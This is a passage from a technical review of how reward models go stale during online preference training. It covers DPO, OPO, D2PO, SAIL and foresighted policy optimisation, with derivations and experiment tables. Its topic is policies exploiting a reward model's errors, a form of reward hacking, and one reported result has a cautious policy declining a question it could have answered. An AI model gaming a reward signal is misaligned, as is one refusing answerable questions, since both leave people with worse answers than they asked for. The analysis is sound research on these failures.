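|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 9 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 21 | 16 |

The initial policy writes answers of length 1 to 3, and a developer trains a linear reward model, $r_\phi(y) = \phi y$, on gold-labelled pairs of them, where $y$ is the answer's length. The longer answer wins every pair, so the model learns a positive $\phi$, scores longer answers higher, and labels all of these pairs correctly.

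Online DPO then makes the answers longer, which at first improves them. But once the policy writes lengths 4 to 7, the reward model labels only one of five pairs correctly, 5 over 4. The sixth pair, 4 and 6, ties under the gold reward and isn't counted. On lengths 6 to 8 the reward model gets every pair wrong. Its agreement with gold has dropped from 100% to 20% and then to 0%, although neither the reward model nor the gold reward has changed.

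A linear model retrained on gold-labelled pairs of lengths 4 to 7 would learn a negative $\phi$, because the shorter answer wins four of the five untied pairs. It would label those four pairs and every pair of lengths 6 to 8 correctly. It would get every pair of lengths 1 to 3 wrong, but the policy no longer writes answers that short.

### Why more old labels do not help

Ackermann and colleagues make the general argument. Let $\phi^\circ$ be the weights that minimise the reward model's loss on the initial policy's answers, given unlimited labels. Let $\phi^*_t$ be the weights that minimise the loss $\mathcal{L}_t$ on answers from the policy at step $t$. Then

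$$\mathcal{L}_t(\phi^\circ) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_t(\phi^*_t)$$

This follows from the definition of a minimum. The two sides are equal if the policy has not changed, but in general $\phi^\circ$ is not the best choice for later answers. More labels on the initial policy's answers only bring the trained weights closer to $\phi^\circ$, so they cannot remove the difference. An estimate is inconsistent if it does not approach the right value as the data grow. The reward model becomes inconsistent after the first policy update, and so, in general, do the policy updates that depend on it. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that training may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited labels and training time.

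This analysis concerns reinforcement learning, which uses the scores themselves. OPO uses only the ranking of the two scores. A linear model with $\phi = 1$ and one with $\phi = 2$ have different losses but give the same labels, so a model with a higher loss hurts OPO only if it also ranks the answers differently.

The argument also assumes, as Ackermann and colleagues state, that the reward model generally cannot represent the true reward exactly. In the length example, a straight line cannot represent the curve. In their two-dimensional illustration, a network with four hidden units has the same limitation because the reward surface has many peaks.

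Without this premise, the conclusion can fail. Let the reward model be quadratic in length, $r(y) = ay + by^2$, and let annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with the gold reward. Length 2 then beats length 1 with probability $\sigma(7)$, and length 3 beats length 2 with probability $\sigma(5)$. With enough labels, the reward model recovers both gaps, so $a + 3b = 7$ and $a + 5b = 5$. The solution, $a = 10$ and $b = -1$, is the gold reward. The model therefore ranks lengths 7 and 8 correctly even though no answer in its training data was longer than 3, and its best weights are the same for every policy.

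Learning from data that quality levels off would take many labels, because the evidence comes from upsets, in which the answer with the lower reward wins. Length 2 beats length 3 only about once in 150 comparisons, and length 1 beats length 2 about once in 1,100. With a few hundred labels, a model in which quality keeps rising would fit almost as well. If the gold source always picks the answer with the higher reward, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Ackermann and colleagues, there are no upsets, and any quadratic that rises from length 1 to length 3 labels the training pairs perfectly. A reward model can go stale because it is too simple or because several reward functions fit its data. More labels from the initial policy help only with the second problem, if at all.

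Ackermann and colleagues also give a bound for finite data. With $n$ labelled pairs from the initial policy, the trained weights $\hat\phi$ satisfy, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_0(\hat\phi) - \mathcal{L}_0(\phi^\circ) \;\le\; 4\,\mathfrak{R}_n + C\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}$$

$C$ is the largest possible loss on a pair. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how well reward models of the chosen type can fit random labels on $n$ pairs, and it is larger for more flexible models. Both terms shrink as $n$ grows, and the last one halves when $n$ quadruples. But $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss on the initial policy's answers, so the bound does not cover answers from later policies.

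For later answers, they compare the ordinary reward model with one that corrects for the shift by reweighting the old labels. Their upper limit on the difference in loss is

$$\big[\mathcal{L}_t(\hat\phi) - \mathcal{L}_0(\hat\phi)\big] + \big[\mathcal{L}_0(\phi^*_t) - \mathcal{L}_t(\phi^*_t)\big]$$

They describe both brackets as positive whenever the two policies differ, but this does not follow from the definitions. If the later answers are easier to rank, even the old reward model may have a lower loss on them, making the first bracket negative. With unlimited data, only the sum is certain to be at least zero. A positive upper bound also doesn't prove that any difference exists. The simpler inequality between $\phi^\circ$ and $\phi^*_t$ is the sounder basis for the argument.

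### Preferences that no score can represent

Given enough data, a more flexible reward model solves the problem in the length example, but it does not help if no set of scores fits people's preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes a population with three types of people and three answers, A, B and C. The first type always prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B. Each type is indifferent between the other pairs. If the types are equally common, B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each two times in three, and no set of scores can reproduce this cycle.

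The best-fitting scores then depend on how often the policy writes each answer. Suppose it writes A and B equally often and C very rarely. Comparisons between A and B dominate the fit, which places B 0.69 above A, with C halfway between them. This reward model scores B above C, although two-thirds of people choose C. If the policy later stops writing A, only one annotator in three agrees with the reward model's label for the remaining pair. A larger reward model of the same type would make the same error.

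Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. They then train towards a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats under the preference model. They argue that a preference model essentially does not depend on the policy that produced its training data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best prediction for a pair is the share of people who prefer the first answer, whichever policy produced the pair. A developer who collects data in several rounds could therefore keep adding to the same preference model, while a reward model would have to be completely relearned.

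This compares an ideal preference model with a reward model whose assumptions fail. When people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model can represent the reward, its best weights don't depend on the policy either, as the quadratic example shows. Both types of model also need relevant data. A preference model trained on lengths 1 to 3 has no examples that show whether length 6 beats length 7. Munos and colleagues accept that the preference model may still depend on the policy when data is finite or models are approximate, but they generally expect it to depend less on the policy than a reward model does. One reason they give for their method's KL penalty is that a preference model may be more accurate on answers from a reference policy, such as the one that supplied its training data.

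Their experiments do not test the claim. On a summarisation task with PaLM 2 Large as the judge, one variant of their method beat a standard reward-model baseline in 60% of comparisons, but they say the experiments are not meant to show that one approach is better.

### What wrong labels do to DPO

The calculations under this heading are the author's own, not published results. For a pair of answers, let $m$ be the policy's margin in favour of the one that gold prefers:

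$$m = \beta\, h_\theta(y_{\text{better}}) - \beta\, h_\theta(y_{\text{worse}})$$

If the label is right, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative pushes the margin up with strength $1 - \sigma(m)$. If the label is wrong, the loss is $-\log\sigma(-m)$ and the push is downwards, with strength $\sigma(m)$. When labels for pairs of this kind are right with probability $p$, the average push is

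$$p\,\big(1 - \sigma(m)\big) - (1 - p)\,\sigma(m) \;=\; p - \sigma(m)$$

Training that starts from the reference policy begins with $m = 0$ and $\sigma(m) = 0.5$, so labels that are always right give an average push of 0.5. A reward model with 80% agreement gives 0.3 and one with 65% gives 0.15, so a staleness of 15 points halves the push. At 50% agreement, the average push is zero at $m = 0$, and the labels pull any positive margin the policy has already learned back towards zero. Below 50%, as on lengths 4 to 7, the policy learns the opposite of the gold preference.

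Errors also limit how far the policy can move from the reference policy. The average gradient reaches zero when $\sigma(m) = p$, at a margin of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and 80% agreement, the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one can grow to about a million times its value under the reference policy. At 65% agreement, the limit is about 490 times.

A reward model can make up for some errors by supplying more labels. To see how many labels this takes, suppose two answers are so close in quality that the gold source picks the better one only slightly more than half the time. A gold label is $+1$ if it favours the better answer and $-1$ otherwise, so its average, $\mu$, is close to zero. If each silver label is a gold label that an independent random error flips with probability $1 - p$, the average silver label is $(2p-1)\mu$.

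Both kinds of label have a variance of about 1. Over $n$ labels, the total signal is $n$ times the average, while the noise grows as $\sqrt{n}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore $\mu\sqrt{n}$ for gold labels and $(2p-1)\mu\sqrt{n}$ for silver labels. To reach the same ratio, a developer needs $1/(2p-1)^2$ times as many silver labels, so each silver label is worth $(2p-1)^2$ gold labels.

| Agreement $p$ | Average push at $m = 0$ | Margin where the push ends | Silver labels per gold label |
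|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 62.5% | 0.125 | 0.51 | 16 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 0.62 | 11 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 1.39 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 2.20 | 1.6 |

The last column gives minimum figures, because gold labels are more informative when the answers are further apart. If the gold source picks the better answer 90% of the time, it takes about 43 silver labels at 62.5% agreement to match one gold label, instead of 16. On Word Collector, D2PO uses 16 silver labels for every gold label it collects during training. The gold labels there come from a program and contain no noise, so the silver labels would need more than 62.5% agreement to contribute as much as the gold labels.

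The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a reward model's errors usually aren't. A frozen reward model gives the same label each time it scores the same pair, and it tends to label similar pairs the same way. In the length example, the labels on lengths 6 to 8 all push the policy in the wrong direction, so collecting more of them only strengthens the mistake.

An average agreement of 62.5% can hide this problem. The errors might be spread evenly over all pairs, or the reward model might be right on every pair of one kind, making up 62.5% of the total, and wrong on every pair of another kind. In the second case, the DPO loss never stops pushing the margins on the mislabelled pairs in the wrong direction. The policy then writes more of the answers that the reward model overrates.

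### Why spend gold labels on a reward model

Silver labels add no information about the gold source beyond what the reward model has already learned, so a developer could instead train the policy directly on the gold labels. The main argument for using a reward model is that judging may be easier to learn than generating. D2PO and the iterative recipe of Dong and colleagues are based on this hypothesis, and Swamy and colleagues (2025) also argue for it in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

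For example, suppose that the gold source prefers whichever answer uses a certain word more often, and that the word is one of 1,024 candidates. A reward model limited to rules of this form can find the word from about ten well-chosen pairs, since each label can rule out half of the remaining candidates. It can then label any pair on any prompt. A policy trained directly on the same ten pairs has to generalise from them to using the word in text on every subject. If the reward model labels the policy's answers, the policy can train on as many examples as the developer can generate.

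Using a reward model saves labels because the model is restricted to simple rules. This restriction let the linear model in the length example learn its rule from only three kinds of pair, but also made it unable to represent the gold reward. A more flexible model could represent it but would need more labels. If judging well is as complicated as writing well, a reward model may need as many labels as the policy would.

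Ackermann and colleagues varied the number of labelled pairs in a summarisation task. DPO trained directly on the labels did better than reinforcement learning with a reward model when there were few pairs, but worse when there were more. They used only one random seed for each run, but the result fits the idea that a reward model becomes a useful labeller only once it has enough data. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from other differences between the two methods, such as the use of fresh answers.

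### When the policy determines the reward model's data

Refreshing a reward model keeps its data up to date, but it also lets the policy determine what the reward model learns next. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that this feedback loop can lead the policy away from what people want.

They model the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with weights $\theta$, is the leader. The reward model, with weights $\phi$, responds by training to convergence on the policy's answers. The result is a bilevel optimisation problem, which has one optimisation inside another:

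$$\max_\theta\; F(\theta) = J\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi \mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi)$$

$J$ is the policy's average score from the reward model, minus the KL penalty. $\mathcal{L}$ is the reward model's loss on the policy's answers. The policy's weights affect $J$ directly and also through the reward model that results from its answers, so the derivative has two parts:

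$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second part, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term, measures how a change in the policy would change the next reward model and, through it, the policy's score. Standard iterative training leaves this term out. The omission matters only when the reward model is refreshed, because the term is zero when the reward model is frozen.

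The length example can show what the omission does, in a simplified version of a case from their appendix. Let the policy write answers of a single length $y$, with a penalty of $0.1y^2$ in place of the KL penalty. The linear reward model trains on the gold scores of these answers, not on comparisons. It fits them exactly with

$$\phi^*(y) = \frac{10y - y^2}{y} = 10 - y$$

Standard training treats $\phi$ as fixed and changes the length until the score's slope, $\phi$, equals the penalty's slope, $0.2y$. When the reward model is refreshed each time, the process settles where $10 - y = 0.2y$, at a length of 8.3 and a gold reward of 13.9, compared with the best possible 25.

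At this point the reward model scores the current answers exactly right, but its slope is wrong, so it predicts that longer answers would be better when they would be worse. New gold labels don't correct the slope, because they all concern answers of the same length and the model already fits them. A policy that took the refresh into account would maximise $(10 - y)y - 0.1y^2$ and settle at a length of 4.5, with a gold reward of 24.8.

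Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for standard training's failure to reach this second kind of solution. For a linear reward model and a gold reward with a single bell-shaped peak, they prove that an idealised version of standard training never leaves the direction set by the initial reward model. It also overshoots the best point in that direction.

With comparisons, whether this happens depends on what the policy's answers are compared with. The pairwise version of the theory pairs an answer from the current policy with one from a fixed reference policy. If the current answer has length 7 and the reference answer has length 2, the longer one wins by 21 to 16, and a linear reward model keeps its positive slope. In OPO, both answers come from the current policy. If they have lengths 7 and 8, the shorter one wins and the slope turns negative, so on-policy pairs correct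 the error in this example. Gauthier and colleagues note that their derivation extends to pairs in which the second answer also depends on the policy, which adds a steering term, but their experiments do not cover this case.

### SAIL: the reward model as leader

*SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reverses the order of the two models. Its outer problem is to find the reward $r$ with the lowest loss on gold-labelled pairs, and its inner problem is to find the optimal policy for $r$. That policy generates the pairs, so this formulation also captures how the reward model's data depend on the policy.

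Solving a bilevel problem usually requires second derivatives, which are too expensive for large models. Ding and colleagues avoid them with the identity behind DPO. Substituting the policy for the reward turns the two problems into one, which is to minimise the online DPO loss with gold labels. The difference from ordinary online DPO is in the gradient, where SAIL adds a term for the effect of $\theta$ on which answers the policy samples:

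$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\, f_\theta(y_w, y_l)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the negative of the DPO loss on the pair, so it is always negative and is closest to zero when the policy's implicit reward strongly agrees with the gold label. The extra term therefore favours pairs that the policy already ranks correctly and with confidence. A policy could produce such pairs by writing better answers, but also by writing one good answer and one obviously bad one. A low loss for the reward model and a high gold reward for the policy are therefore different goals, and the order of the two models determines which one the outer problem optimises.

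SAIL has no separate reward model that could go stale, but its basic version needs a gold label for every new pair. Ding and colleagues also propose a self-improving version that needs only an initial labelled data set. Without new gold labels, this version has the same problem as other methods in which the policy supplies its own preferences.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

Gauthier and colleagues show that the steering term is equivalent to a correction to each answer's score:

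$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\, I(x,y) \big\rangle$$

The influence function $I(x,y)$ describes how the reward model's weights would change if answer $y$ counted slightly more in its training. Moving the weights in the direction $\bar g$ would raise the average score of the policy's answers. The product of the two estimates how much the average score would rise if the policy wrote $y$ more often and the reward model were then retrained.

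Computing the influence function exactly requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as the reward model has weights. Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), uses an approximation. For a reward model trained on gold scores $U(x,y)$, the relaxed version of FPO adds the following term to each answer's score:

$$-\gamma\,\big(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big\|^2$$

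The correction lowers the scores of overrated answers and raises those of underrated ones. It is larger when an answer's score is more sensitive to the reward model's weights, and $\gamma$ sets its overall strength.

This version needs the gold score of every answer it corrects. A lookahead version instead uses the change in the answer's score at the reward model's last update, $r_{\phi_t}(x,y) - r_{\phi_{t-1}}(x,y)$. A drop suggests the reward model had been overrating the answer. The pairwise version does the same with the gap between two scores.

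The full steering term can fail as a safeguard because the quantity $F$ that the leader maximises contains the reward model's score, not the gold reward. If some answers make the next reward model's scores too high, maximising $F$ rewards the policy for writing them. This does not happen in the length example, because the refreshed reward model always matches gold on the current answers. The relaxed version avoids the problem by comparing each score with gold, but this gives the policy gold information that it does not receive in standard training.

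#### Tests on known reward functions

Gauthier and colleagues first tested relaxed FPO with a policy that chooses points in a ten-dimensional space. The gold reward had a single peak, and the reward model was a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Over 4,000 rounds, standard training at first moved towards the peak but failed to reach it, while relaxed FPO came close. Results were similar across five random seeds.

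They also improved standard training without FPO. Widening the hidden layers to 256 units largely removed the failure. The smaller network also did much better when it kept training on all the data collected so far instead of the latest 50 examples, but increasing this window to 500 examples did not consistently help. Alignment collapse was therefore avoidable here even with refreshing. It depended on discarding old data and on a reward model too small for the gold reward, which is also the premise of the argument about fixed reward models.

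#### The Llama-3.2-1B test

In the language-model experiment, the policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta. Training had 500 rounds, with the following steps:

1. The policy writes eight answers, each at most 32 tokens long, to one prompt.
2. The reward model scores the answers. FPO adds its correction.
3. The training code selects the answer with the highest total and trains the policy to imitate it.
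4. The gold source compares the selected answer with one from the frozen starting model, and the reward model trains on the result.

The researchers then gave each trained model the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers without being told which method produced them.

| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's win rate without ties |
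|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

These results are weaker evidence for FPO than they look from the counts. Gauthier and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed, so their significance tests cover variation between questions but not between training runs. The $p$-value of 0.029 for lookahead FPO's advantage is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. Relaxed FPO also used more gold information, drawing on it for all eight answers in each round, 4,000 in total, while standard training used it only for the 500 selected answers.

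The gold source was a frozen copy of the starting model, which scored each answer by the probability it assigned to the text. This score favours a policy that stays close to the starting model, whereas the final test measured truthfulness. The reported comparisons do not include the starting model or show the gold score during training, so they do not establish that standard training collapsed in this experiment or that FPO prevented a collapse.

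Caution may explain part of relaxed FPO's lead. The judge was instructed to penalise confident false statements, and relaxed FPO declined to answer in several published examples, including a question about the United Arab Emirates that the model with standard training had answered correctly.

In this run, the lookahead estimate correctly identified whether the reward model was too confident or not confident enough in an answer, compared with the gold source, in 93% of cases. A reward model's recent updates may therefore indicate the direction of its errors on new answers without additional gold labels.

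#### The assumptions behind the theory

The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Large neural networks do not generally satisfy this assumption, and without it there may be no unique $\phi^*(\theta)$ to differentiate. Gauthier and colleagues checked the curvature at 81 points during the ten-dimensional experiment and found a direction of negative curvature at every one. The policy gradients from the full correction and its approximation still had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. This supports the approximation, but it does not show that either version captures the policy's true effect on the next reward model.

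The theory also assumes that the reward model trains nearly to convergence between policy updates, but in the language-model experiment both models updated once every four rounds. That experiment also trained only the reward model's final layer, which limited the model's capacity. Low capacity was one of the conditions that made collapse more likely in the ten-dimensional experiment, so collapse may be less likely when a developer trains the whole reward model.

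## A controlled comparison with known rewards: the D2PO experiments

Measuring how much freezing the reward model hurts performance requires a gold source that is practical to query throughout training. Singhal and colleagues used programs as the gold source in most of their experiments. This let them run the same training loop with labels from a frozen reward model, with gold labels, and with D2PO, their method that keeps updating the reward model on new gold labels.

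The D2PO experiments use small, old models. Three of the tasks use OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model that Meta released in 2022. A fourth uses the 1.3-billion-parameter version, fine-tuned on 500,000 worked arithmetic expressions, and the chat experiments use Llama-2-7B, from 2023. The reward models start from the same base models. Reward models this small may generalise worse to unfamiliar answers than current ones do, so the direction of the results is more likely than their size to carry over to current models.

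### Four tasks scored by programs

In Word Collector, the policy answers a chat prompt in about 50 words. The gold reward is the number of words from a list of 30 that appear in the answer, so no answer can score above 30. The list contains the most common content words in UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with answers from many language models. The task simulates a reward made up of separate features that rarely occur together.

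The Unique Nouns reward is the number of different nouns in a 50-token answer. Almost every answer contains some nouns, so this is the easiest of the four rewards to raise.

In the Contrastive Distillation task, the policy continues the first few words of a Wikipedia text. The gold reward is the log-probability of the continuation under OPT-1.3b minus its log-probability under OPT-125m. DPO's implicit reward also has the form of a difference between two log-probabilities.

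In Math Expressions, the policy solves a problem such as (((3 \* 7) − 5) − (4 \* (2 − 6))) one step at a time. A program compares each step with the only accepted solution and subtracts a point for every character that would have to change. A perfect solution scores 0. In one published example, the policy wrote 36 instead of 32 in the last step and scored −1.

Bad answers can earn high gold rewards on these tasks. Asked for a time-tracking app, one policy wrote a list that began "Data Strips Construction Instrumentation Store Video Police" and scored 40 on Unique Nouns. On Contrastive Distillation, a row of dots scored 0.41, while two continuations in ordinary sentences scored below zero. This does not invalidate the comparison, because the gold reward defines the target. But policies trained on such rewards may move further from ordinary text than a chat policy would, so a frozen reward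 model may become outdated faster.

### Budgets and the source of the first labels

Singhal and colleagues gave every method the same number of gold labels within each task. DPO and OPO (static RM) received all of them before training. D2PO and OPO (gold) received 1,600 before training and the rest during it.

| Task | Source of the first gold-labelled pairs | Gold budget | Silver labels, OPO (static RM) | Silver labels, D2PO |
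|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word Collector | UltraFeedback | 5,600 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| Unique Nouns | UltraFeedback | 2,600 | 64,000 | 16,000 |
| Contrastive Distillation | OPT-125m's own answers | 3,600 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| Math Expressions | Random generation | 3,600 | 64,000 | 32,000 |

The second column matters for interpreting the results. Singhal and colleagues describe the static methods as learning from answers by the initial policy, but their task descriptions support this only for Contrastive Distillation. For Word Collector and Unique Nouns, they took existing UltraFeedback answers and scored them with the gold program. A reward model trained on those answers has to score unfamiliar text from the first training step, before the policy has changed. This mismatch is not staleness, and Guo and colleagues treat it separately.

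### Fifty thousand old labels against 5,600 mostly new ones

In a preliminary experiment, Singhal and colleagues gave three static methods 50,000 gold labels each, far more than in the main comparison. One was offline DPO. The other two trained a reward model on the labels, froze it, and used it to train the policy with either OPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The final gold rewards were:

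| Task | DPO | OPO (static RM) | PPO (static RM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word Collector | 6.9 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Unique Nouns | 12 | 33.2 | 24.9 |
| Contrastive Distillation | 0.08 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Math Expressions | −17.1 | −3.5 | −13.2 |

OPO (static RM) beat DPO on all four tasks, although both started from the same gold labels and used the same loss. In these experiments, training on new answers with imperfect labels worked better than training on old answers with correct ones, so a frozen reward model can be worth using even if it goes stale.

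The gain from OPO (static RM) over DPO varied widely between tasks. On Unique Nouns, OPO (static RM) nearly tripled DPO's score. The rule "more nouns are better" stays true however far the policy moves, so a reward model that has learned it should remain accurate. On Word Collector, the gain was less than one word.

OPO (gold) reached 16.2 on Word Collector, using 1,600 gold labels before training and 4,000 during it. It scored about twice as high as OPO (static RM) with about one-ninth as many gold labels.

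The 16.2 comes from the best of eight configurations that Singhal and colleagues tried on this task, so it may overstate how well OPO (gold) performs. But even the simplest configuration, with one update per gold label, scored 12.1. The initial round of DPO on 1,600 pairs is also unlikely to explain the lead, since DPO on 50,000 pairs reached only 6.9. More seriously, 7.8 is the score at the end of the run, so an earlier checkpoint would have scored higher if the gold reward rose and then fell as the policy exploited the reward model.

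The result fits the theoretical argument that more labels on old answers cannot fully correct a reward model once the policy's answers have changed. It does not establish that staleness was the cause. The reward model was trained on UltraFeedback, so it may have judged OPT-125m's answers poorly from the start.

### The limits of training on gold labels alone

Gold labels are never stale when they arrive, but 4,000 of them support few policy updates. On Word Collector, Singhal and colleagues tried to get more from each label by either repeating the updates on each new batch or using experience replay, which mixes in pairs from the most recent 128 or 512.

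| Use of the 4,000 gold labels | Pairs used for updates, counting repeats | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pass | 4,000 | 12.1 |
| 2 passes | 8,000 | 14.9 |
| 4 passes | 16,000 | 16.2 |
| 8 passes | 32,000 | 12.3 |
| 16 passes | 64,000 | 2.1 |
| Replay from the last 128 | 12,000 | 14.5 |
| Replay from the last 512 | 12,000 | 12.1 |
| More replay from the last 128 | 20,000 | 11.2 |

The collapse at sixteen passes may be because the DPO loss never reaches zero, which means repeated passes over a small batch can move the policy a long way based on a few pairs.

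Replay did not help either. Of the two runs with 12,000 pairs, the one with the longer replay memory scored lower. The labels on older pairs were still correct, but the policy had changed since generating those answers, which may explain the lower score. With so few runs, the difference could also be due to chance.

The best number of passes depends on the task. Four passes also beat one on Unique Nouns and Contrastive Distillation, but two worked better on the chat tasks.

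The OPO (gold) score of 16.2 therefore does not show how well a policy would do in a full-length run with only correct labels. Such a run would need 64,000 gold labels, which a word-counting program could supply at almost no cost. Singhal and colleagues do not report one because they wanted to imitate a setting in which gold labels are expensive. The gap between 7.8 and 16.2 may therefore understate the benefit of perfect labels.

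### The comparison with equal gold budgets

In the main experiment, Singhal and colleagues compared D2PO with the other methods at the gold budgets in the first table. They measured the gold reward on 200 held-out prompts, averaged over three runs. The two methods that learned only from old gold labels, DPO and OPO (static RM), did much worse than D2PO and OPO (gold).

D2PO also did better than OPO (gold) on three tasks. It reached a higher reward on Word Collector and Contrastive Distillation, and it reached the maximum sooner on Unique Nouns. On these tasks, the refreshed reward model helped by letting the policy train on many more distinct pairs than the gold labels alone could cover.

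Singhal and colleagues probably name the wrong task when they write that D2PO reached a reward of about 35 on Word Collector after 100 gold labels, while OPO (gold) needed 300. A reward of 35 is impossible on Word Collector, where the maximum is 30, and the best OPO (gold) configuration scored 16.2 there with all 4,000 labels. It would fit Unique Nouns, where OPO (static RM) reached 33.2 and published examples score 35 and 40. Singhal and colleagues also write in the caption of the results figure that D2PO reached its maximum faster on Unique Nouns.

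If so, the saving is smaller than the threefold difference suggests. The counts of 100 and 300 leave out the 1,600 gold labels that both methods received before training. With these included, D2PO used 1,700 and OPO (gold) used 1,900, a saving of about 11%. Singhal and colleagues found that this initial training did not change how the methods ranked, so a run without it might show a larger saving, but they give no figures for one.

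With 50,000 old labels, a frozen reward model brought the policy to 33.2 on Unique Nouns, close to D2PO's 35. On an easy reward with plentiful labels, freezing the reward model seems to have reduced final quality only slightly, although it required many more gold labels than D2PO.

On Math Expressions, D2PO had no clear advantage over OPO (gold). Singhal and colleagues conclude only that the gain may depend on the setting. D2PO relies on judging being easier to learn than generating, which may not hold for arithmetic. To score a solution by its distance from the correct one, a reward model has to work out most of the correct solution itself, whereas it can score a word count without that knowledge.

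### The reward models' agreement with gold

The final rewards show that old labels were worse, but not that the reward model became less accurate during training. To test this directly, Singhal and colleagues sampled pairs from the policy at different points in the OPO (static RM) runs and counted how often the frozen reward model agreed with the gold program. They used the reward model trained on 50,000 labels.

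On most tasks, the fixed reward model's agreement with the gold labels fell as training went on, with the largest declines on Word Collector and Math Expressions. At some points it was about 50%, no better than chance. By then, the policy may already have learned much of what it could from the reward model. On Math Expressions, OPO (static RM) still finished far ahead of DPO.

Falling agreement has two possible explanations besides an outdated reward model. The policy trained on this reward model's labels, so it may have learned to exploit the model's errors, including those present from the start. The pairs may also have become harder to judge. On Word Collector, for instance, two answers from a well-trained policy may differ by a single listed word.

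In the D2PO runs, Singhal and colleagues took pairs from the policy throughout training and labelled them with two reward models, the refreshed one and the one D2PO started with. The refreshed model's accuracy stayed above chance and improved during training, while the starting model was often less accurate.

Because both models judged the same pairs, harder pairs cannot explain the gap between them. The refreshed model's success shows that the pairs could still be ranked. The starting model became less accurate even though the policy was no longer training on its labels, so continued exploitation of its errors cannot be the whole explanation. The remaining difference is the training data. The refreshed model was trained on newer answers, but also on more gold labels in total, up to 5,600 on Word Collector against 1,600 for the starting model.

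The policy's own implicit reward, measured in the same way, often agreed with the gold labels less than the refreshed reward model did. This is some evidence for D2PO's assumption that a separate reward model captures information about the gold source that the policy has not yet learned.

With Llama-2-7B as the policy and EurusRM, a public reward model, as the gold source, the refreshed reward model also did better than the starting one earlier in training, but by less than on the synthetic tasks. The difference may be smaller because a chat policy moves less far, the larger reward model generalises better, or the runs were shorter, but the experiment does not separate these explanations.

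### How fast a reward model recovers

Singhal and colleagues also tested how much a few new labels help. They took a reward model trained only on the initial data and trained it further on 5 or 50 gold-labelled pairs of answers from the first 6.25% of D2PO's training runs. They then tested it on 250 other pairs from the same part of training and on pairs from the next 6.25%. They did the same with a discriminator trained with the DPO loss, which scores answers by its implicit reward. They averaged each result over several small training sets.

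| Test pairs | Reward model, no new labels | Reward model, 5 new | Reward model, 50 new | DPO, no new labels | DPO, 5 new | DPO, 50 new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word Collector, same stretch | 60 | 61 | 62 | 56 | 56 | 56.5 |
| Word Collector, next stretch | 57 | 59.5 | 60 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Contrastive Distillation, same stretch | 43 | 57 | 57 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Contrastive Distillation, next stretch | 53 | 57 | 55 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
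| Unique Nouns, same stretch | 48 | 56.5 | 56 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Unique Nouns, next stretch | 48 | 56 | 56 | 41 | 41 | 41 |

The figures are percentages of agreement with the gold labels. Without new labels, the reward model was close to chance on Unique Nouns and below chance on one of the Contrastive Distillation tests, even though the policy had completed only a small part of its training. The reward model had done as well as the DPO discriminator on held-out pairs like its training data, but the published comparison doesn't give those accuracies, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement was there from the start.

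Five new labels raised the reward model's agreement with the gold labels by 14 points on Contrastive Distillation and by 8.5 on Unique Nouns. The new labels helped because they covered current answers. Their number can hardly explain the gains, since five is very few compared with the initial training set. A test on 250 pairs has a margin of error of about six points, so the changes of one or two points on Word Collector could be noise.

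Five pairs also cannot teach a reward model much detail. Reversing all of the model's predictions would turn 43% agreement into exactly 57%, so the new labels may only have overturned one misleading rule, such as a preference for longer text. Forty-five further labels brought no clear improvement on any of the three tasks. The best agreement in the table is 62%. By the noisy-label calculation in the theory section, a silver label at 57% agreement is worth only about one-fiftieth of a gold one. If silver labels account for much of D2PO's success, its reward model must have become considerably better later in training.

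Five labels changed none of the DPO discriminator's six results, and fifty changed only one, by half a point. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the reward model adapts faster because its loss trains it only to tell answers apart, but they call the evidence initial and not conclusive.

### Separate judges and self-judging policies

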